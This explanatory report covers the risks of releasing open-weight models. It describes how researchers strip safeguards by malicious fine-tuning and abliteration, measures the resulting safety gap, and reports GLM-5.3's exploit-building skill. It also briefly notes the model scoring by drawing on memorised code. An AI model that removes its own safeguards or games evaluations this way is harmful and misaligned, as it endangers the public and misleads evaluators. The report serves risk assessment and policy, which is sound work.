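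In mid-2025 the main developers did not seem to be estimating the worst case. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what they had published and found that Meta had given no figures from its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, Alibaba had apparently tested Qwen2.5 only with its safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, released a month later.

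### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and after mild tuning of the settings it kept its general abilities.

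For biology, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked. The training data mixed public question sets with OpenAI's own material, including laboratory protocols with errors that o3, a closed OpenAI model, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have.

The shipped model scored zero on long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored above the human expert level of roughly 20%, an ability the developer would have missed by testing only the shipped version. The fine-tuned model remained below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though part of its training targeted that skill.

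Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web search. It generally scored higher than the other open models, but its lead was clear on only one of the first four tests.

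Both comparisons are uneven. The rival open models had no malicious fine-tuning, so their worst cases are probably higher than their scores, and gpt-oss looks like a bigger step than it was. The other comparison used a version of o3 that never refuses, which was not available to the public. Wallace and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into harmless ones. gpt-oss may therefore have added more to what attackers could do than this comparison suggests.

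For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges that require breaking into a test system to find a hidden string. The model then did slightly better than before on professional-level challenges, though within the margin of error, and it never beat o3. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from lapses that would spoil any long task, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too early.

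Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. An internal advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement provided a partial check.

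### What a better-funded attacker could add

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit. Their cybersecurity training set was small and had no examples of real flaws unknown to a program's makers. They gave the model basic tools, whereas other researchers have had better results from systems in which one agent plans and assigns tasks to others. An attacker could also continue the model's pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. This could supply missing facts, whereas reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using what it already knows.

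A worst-case estimate matters most until a stronger open model appears. By late 2026, for example, an attacker could have GLM-5.3 write training examples for gpt-oss, but would do better to use GLM-5.3 itself. A developer needs a larger safety margin if its model leads the field, because attackers will put more work into that model.

Most developers lack OpenAI's budget and data, but they can still run the cheap attacks (abliteration and ordinary fine-tuning) and give the altered model a browser and a terminal. They should publish how much they spent and whether the model's scores were still rising when they stopped, because if so, the worst-case estimate is only a lower limit.

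### How the gap grows with model size

FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit is free software for a simpler version of this test. It measures a model, strips its safeguards by fine-tuning or abliteration, and measures it again. For each version it computes

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions correct

and the safety gap is the difference between the two versions. The first factor comes from about 1,100 requests on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The second comes from WMDP, the test that O'Brien and colleagues used, whose questions models rarely refuse.

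Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and hardly changed when the researchers removed the safeguards. The released models generally complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

Suppose that every model complies with 4% of requests before its safeguards are removed and 95% afterwards. The smallest model then goes from 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.02 to 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52, and the largest from 0.03 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe as released, but removing the safeguards adds 0.50 for the small model and 0.78 for the large one. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters showed the same trend. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model's test result holds for a larger model in the same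 family.

The trend is more informative than the absolute numbers. A model that knew no biology but always picked the longest option and complied with every request could score 0.46. The formula also multiplies results from two different sets of questions, and a model that picks the right option in a harmless question may still give a wrong answer to a dangerous one. Dombrowski and colleagues say their measure may overstate the danger for this reason.

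Larger models also lost less quality when fine-tuning stripped their safeguards. The fine-tuning used 51 harmful examples and lowered the rated quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Abliteration barely affected quality, though the researchers could not run it on the 405-billion model.

### What a release adds to what is already available

Even an accurate worst-case score does not settle whether to publish. If attackers can already download something equally harmful, one more such model changes little. Marginal risk is the difference:

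marginal risk = harm possible with the new model − harm possible without it

Test scores can only approximate either term. Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of dangerous test tasks as shipped and 38% after worst-case tuning, while the best open model already public completes 35%. The table adds other invented baselines.

| The 38% compared with | Baseline score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
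| The same model as shipped | 10% | +28 |
| The best public open model, as tested | 35% | +3 |
| That open model after the same worst-case tuning | 42% | −4 |
| A closed model through its API, with safeguards on | 12% | +26 |
| A person with a search engine and no AI | 6% | +32 |

A developer who wants to publish can choose the second or third row, and someone who opposes release can choose the last. The first row measures the safety gap, which is how much the safeguards were hiding, not what attackers already had. The third row is the best comparison for deciding whether to add one more open model, because attackers can tune the old model as well as the new one. It also takes the most work, since the developer has to attack a competitor's model as hard as its own. The fourth row is relevant if no comparable open model exists.

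The small differences in the table may be due to chance. If each score came from a separate set of 100 tasks, chance alone could shift the three-point difference by about 13 points either way. Some tasks may also matter more than others. If the extra three points include a step at which every earlier attacker had failed, the release could add considerable risk.

A more serious weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. If five developers in a row each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last, the best public score rises from 35% to 50%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. A developer could decide in advance not to publish any model that scores above a set limit, whatever else is available. But if a competitor has already published a model above it, sticking to the limit prevents little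 harm.

### How capable open models have become at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes mainly from a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

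The institute would not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, matched at least part of it. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's finding, published on 17 September, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests at Anthropic, it could build complete exploits without human help, an ability Anthropic had first announced for Mythos Preview five months earlier. They concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and that defenders can benefit from it too.

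Others measured the same model in different ways. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from several benchmarks. An August 2026 news report by Baptista and Chen gives Z.ai's own scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular.

| Test of GLM-5.3 | Result |
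|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier |
| ExploitBench, which tests building exploits (Z.ai's figures) | 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5 |
| Timed exploit building (Z.ai's figures) | 130 tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5 |
| Irregular's 13 multistage attacks | Completed three at least once and refused none |

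Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. It had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is consistent with open-weight models lagging closed ones by several months.

Tests that ask a model to find security flaws may overstate its skill, because a model that has memorized the correct version of the code can find the flaw by comparison. When Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code memorized in training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The 84.5% that Z.ai reported on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, may be inflated for the same reason, although Irregular has also seen closed models use memorized code this way.

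*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) is harder to dismiss because it targeted current software. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the update reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Using only information that was public when each version came out, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. The researchers told the model it was a security exercise, and it never refused.

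The $1,000 figure doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including experiments to build a realistic test environment, and around the same amount on Google Chrome without breaking it. They don't claim to know whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

### What misuse has come to light

There is much less evidence of harm than of capability. The number of uncensored copies online doesn't show how people use them, and the clearest documented misuse of open weights still involves image generators.

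The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the models people had feared, and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release. Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", and a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed soon afterwards. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stands by the argument but doubts that "fine" was the right word for what will be an expensive change in how companies maintain software.

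Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risks more seriously, agreed in *AI #192* at the end of October that there had been no major damage. Most of the important hacks so far had come from security testers and well-meaning hackers. Mowshowitz did not expect that to last.

This is reasonable evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weak evidence that open models add little harm. Nobody logs what a private copy does, and victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used. The October disclosures don't prove that open models add a lot of harm either, because defenders using closed models could have found the same flaws. Better evidence would come from investigators recovering an attacker's files and identifying the model, or from a measurable change in how soon attacks begin after a fix is published.

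### Whether to withhold the most capable weights

People who would withhold the weights point out that nobody can undo a release, even if the danger turns out to be large. If a developer waits and the danger turns out to be small, researchers and companies have lost some months of use. Waiting also gives defenders time to fix flaws with the help of closed models.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds most criminal groups back, so an agent that helps with many tasks could change how they work even if it isn't brilliant at any of them. One person could direct several such agents through the stages of a break-in. Anthropic was able to document criminals working this way because they used its service, but no provider would be watching if they ran a model on their own hardware. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates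 AI hacking threat* (2026) describes similar worries among security researchers about how cheap these abilities are becoming.

Lambert argues for publishing on the grounds that finding a flaw is not the same as causing harm. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if the attacker also gets victims to visit a prepared page. Many attacks depend on several such conditions, and defenders can interrupt them at any stage. Companies also respond to new threats. Lambert therefore expects the existing contest between attackers and defenders to continue at a faster pace, and notes that the predictions of crippling damage can be tested against what happens.

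Other supporters of open models put more weight on independence. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) mentions that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on one of them would have had to replace it at once. A company that had downloaded an open model would not have had this problem. SecureWorld's *Alert* draws the opposite lesson, that a government can switch off a closed model but not an open one.

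Open weights also help research and defence. Researchers need the weights to study refusal directions and test fine-tuning attacks, and the UK AI Security Institute uses open models in some of its safety research. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Lawfare published a related argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and that governments should put more effort into securing their systems.

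However, defenders can sometimes find flaws without public weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This weakens the argument that open weights help defenders more than the argument that they make users independent of providers, since Anthropic chose who took part. The case for withholding weights depends on other developers also withholding theirs. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so if one developer withholds its weights, this may delay attackers only until another publishes a comparable model. A few months can still be useful if defenders spend them fixing the software that attackers would target.

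### Choosing a form of release

Developers have options between publishing at once and publishing nothing.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | Everyone can study, adapt and rely on the model | Defenders get no head start |
| Staged release, with selected partners first | Time for tests and repairs | Once the weights are public, the risk is the same as with a full release |
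| Vetted access to a hosted model | The provider can monitor use, improve filters and close accounts | Users depend on the provider, which may exclude legitimate ones |
| No outside access | Little misuse unless someone steals the weights | Outside researchers and defenders get no benefit |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. On 14 August 2026, it announced a two-week hold during which only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, Axios reported. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

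The two-week hold gave partners a chance to find and report flaws before attackers had the model. But two weeks is a short time to repair hundreds of projects and get the updates to users. Simple attacks also defeated the strengthened safeguards. Z.ai said it would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users, which can work on its own service but can't restrict skills in the published weights.

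Delaying release for longer would give defenders more time. An open-weight developer could give vetted users access for several months, then publish the weights once other public models had caught up, so that the release added little risk. But outside researchers and smaller companies would have to wait, and a competitor might win users by publishing first.

Full release is reasonable for a model that adds little risk even after worst-case tuning, provided its score is also below the developer's absolute limit, because holding it back would achieve almost nothing. If a model is clearly ahead of every open rival at something dangerous, vetted access is safer because the developer can still publish the model later. A two-week delay suits a model in between, or one with known flaws that partners can fix in that time.

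### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows developers to publish weights but imposes duties on those who do. These duties began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and a description of its architecture, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

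The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models (including with adversarial attacks), and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

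The United States has no comparable federal statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by then. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the weights are public. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

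Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 explicitly requires developers to test a maliciously fine-tuned version of a model. But fine-tuning is one of the most obvious routes to misuse of an open-weight model, so a risk assessment that leaves it out is incomplete. Lawmakers can amend these rules, so a developer should check the text in force on the planned release date.
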